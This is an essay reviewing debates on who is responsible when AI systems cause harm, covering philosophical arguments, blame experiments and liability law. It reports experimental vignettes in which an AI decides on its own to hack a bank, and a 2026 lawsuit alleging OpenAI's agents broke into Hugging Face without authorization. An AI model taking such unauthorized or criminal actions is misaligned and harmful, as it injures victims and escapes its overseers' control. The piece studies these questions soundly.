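Johnson had earlier taken a more careful position in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014). She objects that Matthias and Sparrow treat technological development as if it followed a logic of its own. She argues that engineers, funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all push it in different directions. In her view, a responsibility gap would require some people to choose to build machines that nobody can control and others to choose to accept them. Society would also have to choose to accept that nobody is responsible for what the machines do. Johnson does not rule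 out such a gap, but she argues that it would result from human choices and not from the technology alone.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the gap is inevitable, but it does not show that anyone would be to blame for the gap. Many people make the choices, and most of them have little influence over the result. Johnson is also writing mainly about accountability, which she describes as a relationship in which one party owes an explanation to another, who may ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose consequences. A society can decide in advance that engineers will owe such explanations, but whether they are guilty depends on what they do.

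### How far back blame can reach

Philosophers who defend tracing often begin with the example of a drunk driver. He may be too drunk to control the car when he hits a pedestrian, but we still blame him because the harm traces back to his choice to start drinking, which he made while sober and in control.

Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, objects that many cases of this kind fail the knowledge condition, because the person controlled the earlier choice but could not have foreseen where it would lead. According to Vargas, we can give up tracing, refine our understanding of what people have to know, or accept that they are responsible less often than we suppose.

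His best-known example is Jeff, a middle manager who is completely insensitive when he has to tell employees they have lost their jobs. His rudeness is now second nature, but as a teenager he set out to become a jerk because he thought it would make him popular. We want to blame him for how he treats the employees, yet at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen that he would one day be laying people off.

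In *Truth About Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini reply that each of Vargas's cases lacks at least one feature it needs to be a problem for tracing. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, explains that their strategy is to find the right description of the later conduct. The teenage Jeff could not foresee that he would humiliate these particular employees, but he could foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, also thinks that a closer look at the knowledge condition makes tracing much less problematic.

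It is hard to decide how precisely developers must be able to foresee an accident before they are to blame for it. Anyone who releases software can foresee that something may go wrong, but this doesn't suggest any particular precaution, and if it were enough, developers would be to blame for every accident. If they had to foresee the exact accident, they would almost never be to blame. A reasonable compromise is to require that they could foresee it under a description specific enough for a careful person to act on, such as "it may run into a small child".

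Matthias also imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns to gallop to save its battery and then injures a child in the apartment. Sony may not have foreseen the galloping, but it could foresee that a robot moving around a home might hit a child, and it could have limited the robot's speed. The elevator's manufacturer could similarly have programmed it never to keep anyone waiting more than a few minutes, so neither case is a clear example of a responsibility gap.

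Matthias might reply that the makers know only how often such machines go wrong. Even if we know that 97% of elevators work almost perfectly, he says, this does not guarantee against errors and so does not help us assign responsibility. But we often blame people for taking statistical risks. For example, we blame a drunk driver for setting off even though he will probably get home without hurting anyone.

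Perhaps we don't need tracing. *In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer, 2016) reports Matt King's argument that recklessness or negligence fully explains why we blame people in these cases. On this view, a manager who lets an AI agent write engine software without checks is negligent when she delegates the task. An investigator then need only examine that decision and what the manager should have known at the time.

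Whichever view is right, there may be nobody to blame for two kinds of harm. The first is harm of a kind that no reasonable person would have foreseen. Such cases should become rarer for any given technology, since one accident makes similar ones foreseeable, though new systems can cause new kinds of unforeseen harm. The second is harm that people foresaw and took reasonable precautions against, like the false alarm about cancer. More experience will not eliminate these cases, because reasonable precautions still leave some risk.

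### The problem of many hands

In other cases people are at fault, but no one is at fault enough to account for what happened. This is the hardest form of the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder form, in which complex technology makes it hard to identify who is responsible. The Volkswagen case was mostly the milder form, because several people had knowingly done something seriously wrong.

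A simple calculation shows how the harder form can arise. Suppose that ten teams each build one part of a system, and that each accepts a 1% chance of having left in a dangerous fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that the system has at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

If ten teams each add a 1% risk to a system, each team's risk may be reasonable while the total risk of almost 10% is unreasonable. If all ten teams work for the same company, we can blame whoever had the job of checking the total, or whoever set up the project without giving anyone that job. But if they work for ten companies that have never dealt with one another, there may be no such person.

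Johnson answers that each group is accountable for its own part. After an accident, investigators can ask whether the design was adequate, whether the parts met their specifications, whether the instructions were clear and whether users followed them. This is the right way to begin, and it works if one part was clearly defective. It works less well in cases like one Kiener describes in *AI and Responsibility*. Carol designs software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, buys tires that save fuel but grip less well on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tires alone would have caused the crash.

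Carol and Dan do not necessarily bear half the responsibility each. Causal scores need not add up to 1, and Kiener quotes Zimmerman's remark that responsibility, similarly, "is not to be cut up, like a pie". The philosopher Sara Bernstein holds that responsibility should be proportionate to a person's causal contribution, but she points out that the size of that contribution depends on one's theory of causation. By the but-for test, Carol and Dan each contributed a great deal. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each contributed less than someone whose action would have been enough by itself.

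These theories measure what people caused, but blame also depends on how badly they behaved. If ten people were each slightly careless, each deserves only mild criticism, even if their combined carelessness caused a disaster. The victims' relatives may therefore feel that something is missing, even after an investigator has correctly identified every mistake.

### Blaming the nearest operator

When responsibility is hard to trace, people may blame whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish found this pattern in accidents involving automated systems, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the systems had limited what the operators could understand and do. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral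 crumple zone". The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot who has only seconds to decide whether to shoot. Software interprets the radar signals and shows him moving icons that identify other aircraft as friends or enemies. If the software labels a friendly aircraft as an enemy and he shoots it down, he made the final decision, but based on information he had no time to check.

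Johnson and Verdicchio's position risks encouraging scapegoating. Someone who is certain that a guilty human exists, but cannot find one in a long chain of companies, has a reason to blame the pilot. Blaming him would do little to prevent another accident, and preventing accidents is Johnson and Verdicchio's main reason for holding humans responsible. They reduce the risk by directing attention away from the operator and toward those who commissioned and designed the system. They would reduce it further if they admitted that an honest search may find no one to blame.

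### Supervision and due diligence

The philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks that self-driving cars and military robots exercise a kind of agency, but as junior partners of the people who supervise them rather than on their own. To find out who is responsible, we should ask whose goals the machine is serving, who can start and stop it, and who is watching what it does. An army that sends out a robot is then more like an officer in charge of a subordinate than a bystander.

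Nyholm's view supports blaming a machine's supervisor, as long as the supervision is real. A commander who watches a robot attack prisoners and does not stop it is to blame for the attack. But Matthias points out that some machines, such as software that directs sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building, are too fast or too complicated to supervise while they run. Sparrow adds that armies will be under pressure to remove human supervisors, who slow weapons down and need communication links that an enemy can attack. If a company keeps someone at a screen who has neither the time nor the information to intervene, calling her a supervisor only makes her convenient to blame. In such cases, Nyholm's questions identify whoever decided to run the machine without effective supervision, and that person may have had good reasons for doing so.

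Verdicchio and Perin argue for "meaningful human control", meaning that people, not algorithms, should keep ultimate control. To achieve it, they want designers, manufacturers, distributors and users to have specific duties to assess a system's risks beforehand and monitor it in use. These duties set a standard of due diligence, and someone who falls short of it can be to blame. If a system has caused harm, people may also suspend, reprogram or destroy it, but only to prevent further harm, not to punish it.

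Verdicchio and Perin's principle of confidence lets a doctor rely on a diagnostic system until there are clear signs of a mistake, and means she does not have to prove her innocence every time the system is wrong. But it does not protect her if she uses the system outside its approved purpose. They mention the objection that she can't notice a mistake unless she checks the system's conclusions, although the point of relying on it is that she doesn't always have to.

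Due diligence makes it easier to find someone to blame because it sets people's duties before anything goes wrong. If developers have a duty to record their tests, for example, a developer who kept no records has already breached it and cannot escape blame by saying that nobody knows what happened. But the standard also protects those who meet it, so if everyone involved with the cancer-detecting system did what they should have done, nobody is to blame for the false alarm.

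Verdicchio and Perin would reduce such cases by barring systems from making medical decisions that a doctor can neither understand nor explain to the patient. Like Sparrow's opposition to autonomous weapons, this avoids the gap by restricting the technology. How much patients would lose depends on the alternative. In a city hospital a doctor can make the diagnosis, but in Matthias's rural clinic the patients might get no diagnosis.

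### Denying that there is a gap

Daniel Tigard thinks much of this debate rests on a confusion. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, says Tigard's argument covers two cases. If we can trace the harm to responsible humans, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, then nobody is. There is no gap in that case either, because it is a mistake to demand that somebody bear the blame.

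Tigard is right that a lack of blame is not always a problem. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and the long delay in radio signals. Nobody is responsible, and society accepts the loss. Tigard agrees with Matthias that there may be no responsible human to find, and disagrees only about whether this leaves something missing. He does not show that victims have nothing left to ask for. The woman who had an unnecessary operation may be wrong to demand that the clinic punish someone, but it is reasonable for her to want an explanation and help with her medical bills. Tigard's argument helps us decide when to stop looking for someone to blame, but it does not establish that anyone has either of the other kinds of responsibility.

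In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, published in February 2025, Oimann and Tollon trace the disagreement over responsibility gaps to an older dispute about what makes a person responsible. One view is that a person is responsible because she had certain capacities, such as control and knowledge, and that we may hold her responsible only if she is. The other view goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that our practices of holding one another responsible, including feelings such as resentment, determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon found that writers who believe in the gap take the first view, and found none who take the second.

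Johnson and Verdicchio draw on both views. They treat responsibility as a practice for influencing people's behavior, which suggests that a society could close a responsibility gap by changing its practice. But they also exclude machines from responsibility because machines lack the capacity to act on intentions. If lacking that capacity can excuse a machine, lacking control or foresight should be able to excuse a human.

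Holding people responsible is not enough to make them responsible. Oimann and Tollon consider a society that began to hold young children morally responsible, which would not make the children responsible. Philosophers who follow Strawson in putting practices first usually answer that resentment must also be fitting. But it does not seem fitting to resent an engineer who took every reasonable precaution.

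### Answerability without fault

Kiener argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. He is writing about answerability, which he thinks does not require fault. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Kiener's main example, which he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and said that the accident had nothing to do with him. The child's parents may ask him what happened, and he should tell them, acknowledge his part in it and assure them that he was being careful. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you fail to do something you have a reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing.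 A father who could not take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologize. The driver could not avoid hitting the child, so the next best thing he can do is answer for it.

When a self-driving truck kills someone, its programmers, testers, safety consultants, interface designers and users all contributed to the accident, and each had some duty to guard against accidents of this kind. Being one of many does not excuse any of them from answering for it, although someone who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer. Someone whose faulty backup system never came into operation is not answerable for the crash, because the system did not contribute to it.

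Whether this refutes Matthias depends on which part of his definition we use. He says a responsible person either should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or is a proper target of attitudes such as resentment and praise. Kiener shows that somebody will usually be responsible in the first sense. But *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* interprets Matthias's gap as one in moral culpability, which is closer to the second sense. Kiener does not try to fill that gap. He holds that the question of blame should stay open until people have answered. He also suggests that with a fair system of answerability, we may not need blame unless those answers reveal a fault.

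Kiener probably overstates the abundance of responsibility. He assumes everyone who helps develop or use an AI system has an obligation to guard against the harm it might do. This is plausible for a tester, but not for someone whose old medical scan became training data without her knowledge. The answers people receive may also disappoint them, because an engineer can explain what she did and why, but perhaps not why the system did what it did. Sparrow thinks the relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. If nobody can reconstruct why a weapon selected its target, no human answer will fully satisfy the relatives.

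Even so, Kiener provides the best defense of Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that a responsible human can always be found. The claim is wrong if "responsible" means deserving blame, but if it means owing an explanation, the claim is right about almost every harm that present AI systems cause, because some of the people who built or deployed the system will have had a duty to guard against the harm.

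### Taking responsibility and repairing the harm

Kiener admits that having many responsible people is also a problem, because victims can't question hundreds of them and it would be arbitrary and unfair to pick out a few. One solution is for someone to step forward. Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch have both argued that people can make themselves responsible for a harm by declaring that they are. Critics reply that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now answers that those who step forward were already answerable, and that volunteering makes it fair for others to hold them to account.

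Doctors may have to decide whether to defer to an AI system without any way of knowing that it is right. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes that doctors, developers and hospitals share responsibility by accepting it voluntarily instead of passing it on. It uses Danaher's term for this, "responsibilization". Sharing responsibility makes the doctor less likely to become a moral crumple zone.

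A person can acquire a duty to repair harm by taking responsibility for it, because someone who promises to investigate an accident, explain it and help the victims is bound by that promise. But taking responsibility does not make someone blameworthy. For example, a hospital director who says "I take full responsibility" for an accident that nobody could have prevented does not become guilty by saying so.

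This solution depends on volunteers, and the companies with the most to lose may be the least willing to volunteer. Legislators can deal with part of this problem by requiring compensation without proof of fault. The engineers who built a system may also have retired or died by the time it harms anyone, and then they can't answer for it. Their company may still exist, but it can explain their decisions only if they recorded what they decided and why.

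## How people assign cause and blame between humans and AI: the experiments

Johnson and Verdicchio think it makes no sense to blame a machine, but many people do so anyway. People can be wrong about who is responsible, so this doesn't show that machines deserve blame. Blaming machines still matters because Johnson and Verdicchio want us to hold humans responsible to motivate them to prevent harm. If people put some of the blame on the machine, the humans behind it may feel less pressure to do so.

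Psychologists usually study such judgments with vignettes, short stories that they change slightly for different groups of participants.

### The bank-hacking experiments

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) report five online experiments with people in the UK and the US. They recruited 50 people for the first, 159 for the second and 160 for each of the others. Participants read about a hack that cost a bank and its clients millions of dollars, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

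In the first experiment, a user asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Johnson and Verdicchio's story about an AI system that designs a defeat device has the same structure. Participants rated the AI 80 for causing the losses and 78 for blame, and rated the user 42 and 45. They saw the AI as blameworthy as well as a cause of the losses.

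Carro and Lagnado next varied how much the AI decided, then swapped the roles so that the AI made the request and the human did the hacking.

| Story | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to make money by hacking the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human tells AI to make money, and AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides to seek money and to hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
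| AI tells human to make money by hacking the bank | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells human to make money, and human decides to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

When the human ordered the hack, participants judged him more harshly than the AI that carried it out. People tend to do the opposite when both are human. In the four studies in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, one person instructed another to do something that killed a victim, and participants thought the one who carried out the instruction was more of a cause and more to blame. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to depart from its instructions.

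Participants judged humans more harshly than AIs for similar conduct. They gave a blame rating of 94 to a human who decided to hack the bank and 74 to an AI that made the same decision. A human whose vague request led to the hack received 50, and an AI that made the same request received 26.

In the version where the AI chose its own goal, the user only told it about his political plans and his wish to fund a campaign, without asking it for anything. Participants still gave him an average blame rating of 49, about the same as the user who had asked for money. Individual ratings varied widely, but some participants apparently wanted to blame a human even when he had done very little.

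The causal ratings also differ from the formal tests of causation. When a human orders a hack and an AI carries it out, the losses depend on both. Participants seemed to agree, because their estimates of how likely the losses would have been without the human and without the AI did not differ significantly. Yet they rated the human 20 points higher than the AI as a cause. Johnson and Verdicchio separate what a party caused from what it intended, but participants' judgments of cause seem to depend partly on intention and control.

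### Adding the developer

The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one version, a user orders the hack, and the developer has released the system despite tests showing that it could suggest ways to attack banks. In the other, the AI decides to hack, and the developer has failed to test it properly.

| Party | Cause: user orders hack | Blame: user orders hack | Cause: AI decides to hack | Blame: AI decides to hack |
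|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 86 | 88 | 38 | 36 |
| AI | 54 | 49 | 73 | 68 |
| Developer | 78 | 78 | 82 | 82 |

Participants blamed the developer more than the AI, even when the AI had decided to commit the crime. Johnson and Verdicchio should welcome this result, since developers can do a great deal to prevent such crimes. When the user ordered the hack, participants still thought the developer had been better able than the user to foresee it.

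Mentioning the developer barely changed the AI's ratings but lowered the user's. In the version where the AI decides to hack, the user's causal rating was 38, down from 51 in the second experiment, and his blame rating was 36, down from 50. His ratings fell even though the new story said he had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, which should have counted against him.

The fifth experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI decided to hack, participants rated the tool 78 as a cause, the language model 69 and the user 25. The user's blame rating fell to 28. He had done the same thing as before, so his rating apparently depended on how many other parties the story named. A company could exploit this by describing its product as a collection of separate agents.

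These last comparisons are less secure than the others because they compare different experiments with different participants. Blame for the user fell after the developer was introduced, but the drop was only just statistically significant. The paper also contains some reporting errors. For example, the three groups in the second experiment add up to 162 people, three more than were recruited.

### Whether people think robots have guilty minds

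Earlier experiments tested whether people blame machines because they think machines have culpable states of mind. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, analyzed the answers of 513 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In their story, Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. The versions differed in whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether many people fell ill or heavy rain prevented any harm.

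How much blame participants assigned depended mostly on whether Jarvis knew. Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, and the type of agent for only about 4%. Participants also attributed knowledge and desire to the robot about as readily as to the human and the company.

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people meant this metaphorically, as Johnson and Verdicchio would suggest. They asked participants how far they agreed that Jarvis "knew", that he "knew" in scare quotes, that he "had information" and that he "was aware". Participants did not prefer the more cautious wordings for the robot. This is weaker evidence that they meant it literally than it seems, because the story said that Jarvis knew, and participants who agreed may have been accepting its premises.

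When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, although this difference was clear only if the robot had known about the pollution. Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that people look harder for a responsible human once someone has been hurt. If so, people's judgments come closer to Johnson and Verdicchio's view when harm actually occurs. However, the effect was small and its cause is uncertain.

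Kneer and Stuart tested recklessness in another 2021 experiment, with 347 American participants. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* describes a robot that uses a fertilizer despite estimating a 20% risk that it will pollute the groundwater. The simplest version of the robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more advanced version had all of these concepts and could form hypotheses about what people think. The most advanced version also had something like emotions.

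Participants saw the simplest robot as much less reckless and less blameworthy than the others. Adding emotions made no significant difference. This fits the idea that something can be at fault for breaching a duty of care only if it can understand that duty. But Kneer and Stuart measured recklessness only by asking whether the robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, and the law requires more than that for recklessness.

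Participants judged the farming company less reckless when its robot was more advanced. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people shift blame from a system's user to the system, but the drop in the company's blame narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). Participants may simply have been judging the company's decision to use the robot, since putting a robot in charge of fertilizer is more careless if the robot does not understand pollution.

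### How seeing a mind in an AI affects blame

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, studied the shift more directly, using data from early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In the first of three studies, 180 participants read stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labeled Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among four parties, on average assigning 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

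Joo's second study changed how the stories described the AI. Some of the 163 participants read about a nameless program, and others about "Tay", a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and has a dog. These details raised the AI's fault rating from 2.4 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants rated each party on its own scale this time, and the company's fault rating was slightly higher in the group that read about Tay, though not significantly.

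In the third study, 101 participants again divided 100%. Giving the AI a name, a personality and the ability to make intentional decisions raised its share from 6% to 10% and lowered the company's from 29% to 23%. Joo used one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give *p*-values of about 0.09 for both changes, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

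The company received less blame only when participants had to divide blame into shares that added up to 100%. When they could give each party as much blame as they liked, blaming the AI more did not reduce the blame given to anyone else. Joo therefore advises caution, and notes that the company always received more blame than the AI.

### Later tests of the same ideas

People still think AI systems have little in the way of a mind. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities, and on average they placed AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in the ability to plan and act. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock.

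Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself at least once. Doing so was at most weakly correlated with how much of a mind participants saw in AI systems (0.12 for planning and self-control, 0.11 for feelings), and neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

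This result suggests that people can blame an AI even if they don't think it is much like a person. Some of the jurors thought that the system had failed to take care. The result does not refute Joo, because Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems that participants used every day, whereas Joo asked about the AI in the story and deliberately made it seem more human.

Joo's other finding, that seeing a mind in an AI can protect its maker from blame, has better support. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* found that describing AIs as agents led people to hold the companies that created them less responsible for the AIs' mistakes. Even people with experience of AI were affected. This evidence supports Fritz and colleagues' fear that calling artifacts "agents" makes it harder to see who is responsible, even though philosophers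 can define the word carefully.

Studies that directly compare humans and machines have produced conflicting results. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found that blame depended on who had broken a rule, not on whether that party was human. But Carro and Lagnado found that people judge humans more harshly than machines for the same decision. Results differ even among studies of driving. Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

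### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

Nguyen and colleagues also tested what happens when people can no longer blame the AI. They told participants that it was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that ran the AI.

Three participants initially gave identical answers about a leaked manuscript, assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's whole share to the company, raising the company's share to 55%. Another increased the other three shares in proportion, giving the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The third gave the victim 25%, the user 45% and the company 30%, which was less than the company's original share.

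Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved at least part of the AI's share to the user or the victim. All 71 moved too much fault away from the company only if the company should take over the AI's entire share, which Nguyen and colleagues do not insist on. If increasing everyone's share in proportion is also reasonable, only 26 of 95 answers (27%) moved too much fault away from the company. Even on this stricter measure, telling people that a machine can't be at fault did not reliably lead them to blame those best able to prevent the harm.

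The financial consequences of assigning fault had little effect on these judgments. Nguyen and colleagues told some participants about legal rules with a threshold, where a small change in fault could greatly change what the victim received or whom the victim could make pay. These participants then moved only 10 of 258 answers across the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned only about rules without a threshold.

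### Whether blaming machines weakens the pressure on people

These results suggest that Johnson and Verdicchio's assumption about motivation is more likely to hold for developers than for users. When Carro and Lagnado's story included a careless developer, participants blamed the developer heavily, whatever they thought of the AI. But they blamed the user less when the story mentioned a developer or divided the AI into parts. Someone who gives an AI agent a vague goal and leaves it unsupervised might reasonably expect others to excuse him.

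The threat of blame also works partly through people's own sense of responsibility. Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, reports an experiment in which people felt less responsible for an outcome when they worked alongside a virtual agent that could act, although their brain activity showed them tracking their own actions more closely. *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out that people who feel less responsible are often more willing to tolerate harm. A manager might therefore become less careful after delegating a task to an AI, even if everyone else would still blame her.

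All the blame studies share some limitations. Participants were mostly people who answer online surveys for money, and Joo notes that such people may be unusually comfortable with technology. They judged invented cases in which nobody they knew had suffered, and they were told facts that a real investigator would have to establish. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, the versions of the story differed in several ways at once, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Carro and Lagnado's stories have the same problem, because the one with a careless developer also has an inattentive user.

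The stories in these experiments may increase blame for machines by describing them as agents. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to hack the bank, and Stuart and Kneer's robot could "take his own decisions". Researchers could test this by presenting the same events as a log of commands and outputs.

A direct test of the motivational assumption would have to measure the precautions people take as well as their opinions. Researchers could ask people to supervise an AI system, tell half of them that others usually blame the system for its mistakes, and see whether that half checked the system's work less often.

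## How courts and statutes divide liability for AI harms

A court needs a defendant who can pay damages or obey an order. An AI system owns nothing and is not a legal person, so a court cannot simply blame the machine, as participants in an online experiment can. Lawyers can therefore accept Johnson and Verdicchio's rule, that an artifact can be part of the cause but never bears the responsibility, without deciding whether the artifact has intentions. They still have to decide which of the people and companies behind the machine are liable.

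### Fault, defects and strict liability

A victim can argue that someone was careless. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) restates the state's general rule that people are responsible for their willful acts and for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". Anyone involved can be careless, but this claim most naturally applies to the business that deployed the system or the person who operated it.

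A product liability claim is brought against the maker and depends on a defect in the product. Gervais and Nay explain that American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, so victims usually had to prove a specific human error. Courts have recently begun to ask instead whether an AI system's design was safe for its foreseeable uses. In practice, this can be close to asking whether the maker was careless. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of the law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and a maker who ignored such an alternative was often careless.

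Strict liability in the fullest sense requires neither carelessness nor a defect. In Germany, the keeper of a car generally has to compensate the people it injures, however careful the driver was. In the United States, employers generally pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully.

These rules lead to different results in Matthias's rural clinic case, where a healthy woman has an operation after a false cancer alarm that is nobody's fault.

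| Basis of the claim | What the victim has to prove | Who can be liable | Who pays for the false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Someone failed to take reasonable care | Any careless developer, deployer or operator | Nobody |
| Product liability | The product was defective | The maker | Nobody, unless the system was less safe than patients could expect |
| Strict liability | The activity or thing caused the harm | Whoever the law names in advance | The clinic or the maker, if the law names it |

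Only strict liability is sure to compensate the victim. A victim can also bring several claims at once. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a California case in which the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI and its chief executive. They claim under both strict liability and negligence, over ChatGPT's design and an alleged failure to warn.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

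Since January 1, 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Legislators passed the rule as Assembly Bill 316. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the state's federation of labor unions among the bill's supporters, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry group TechNet among its opponents.

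The word "used" makes the statute broader than the triad. It covers the company that commissions a system and, on the word's ordinary meaning, the person who operates it, whom Johnson and Verdicchio leave out.

The statute does not make anyone liable, so a victim still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for the claim. The defendant may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to PolicyRisk's *California AB 316*, the parties may also show that other people or companies were at fault. Defendants can therefore shift blame to them but not to the machine, which is close to what Johnson and Verdicchio recommend.

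This leaves Matthias's problem unsolved. A developer can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm by itself, but can still argue that no careful developer could have predicted what it did, and the same evidence could support both arguments. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) relied on the statute when it sued OpenAI on September 29, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST is seeking a court order against further unauthorized access, including by OpenAI's agents, but not damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

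The case may show that the ban achieves little by itself. The ban applies to harm "to the plaintiff", but Hugging Face is not a party. LASST says that the hack forced it to divert staff and money, and OpenAI could reply that the statute does not cover this kind of harm. LASST also accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that this law prohibits accessing a computer system "knowingly and without permission", or causing someone else's system to be accessed that way. The ban takes away one of OpenAI's defenses, but it does not prove that OpenAI knew.

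### The European Union's rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, unless the software is free and open-source and nobody supplies it commercially. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

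Courts applying the directive must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm this behavior causes. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely.

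Manufacturers can still escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may limit this defense. The defense depends on what anyone could have known, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance. But if nobody yet knows how to detect a fault in a model, the victim might go without compensation.

Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not have used the directive against OpenAI.

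In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Once a victim had proved that a developer or user of an AI system was at fault, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Claims against a careless hospital or employer, rather than the maker of the system it used, still depend mainly on national law.

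### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at roughly 62 miles per hour and struck a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* notes that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians.

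In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The jury attributed the other 67% to McGee and put the victims' losses at about $129 million.

| | McGee | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fault | 67% | 33% |
| Share of the $129 million in losses | about $86 million | about $43 million |
| Punitive damages | none | $200 million |
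| Total | about $86 million | about $243 million |

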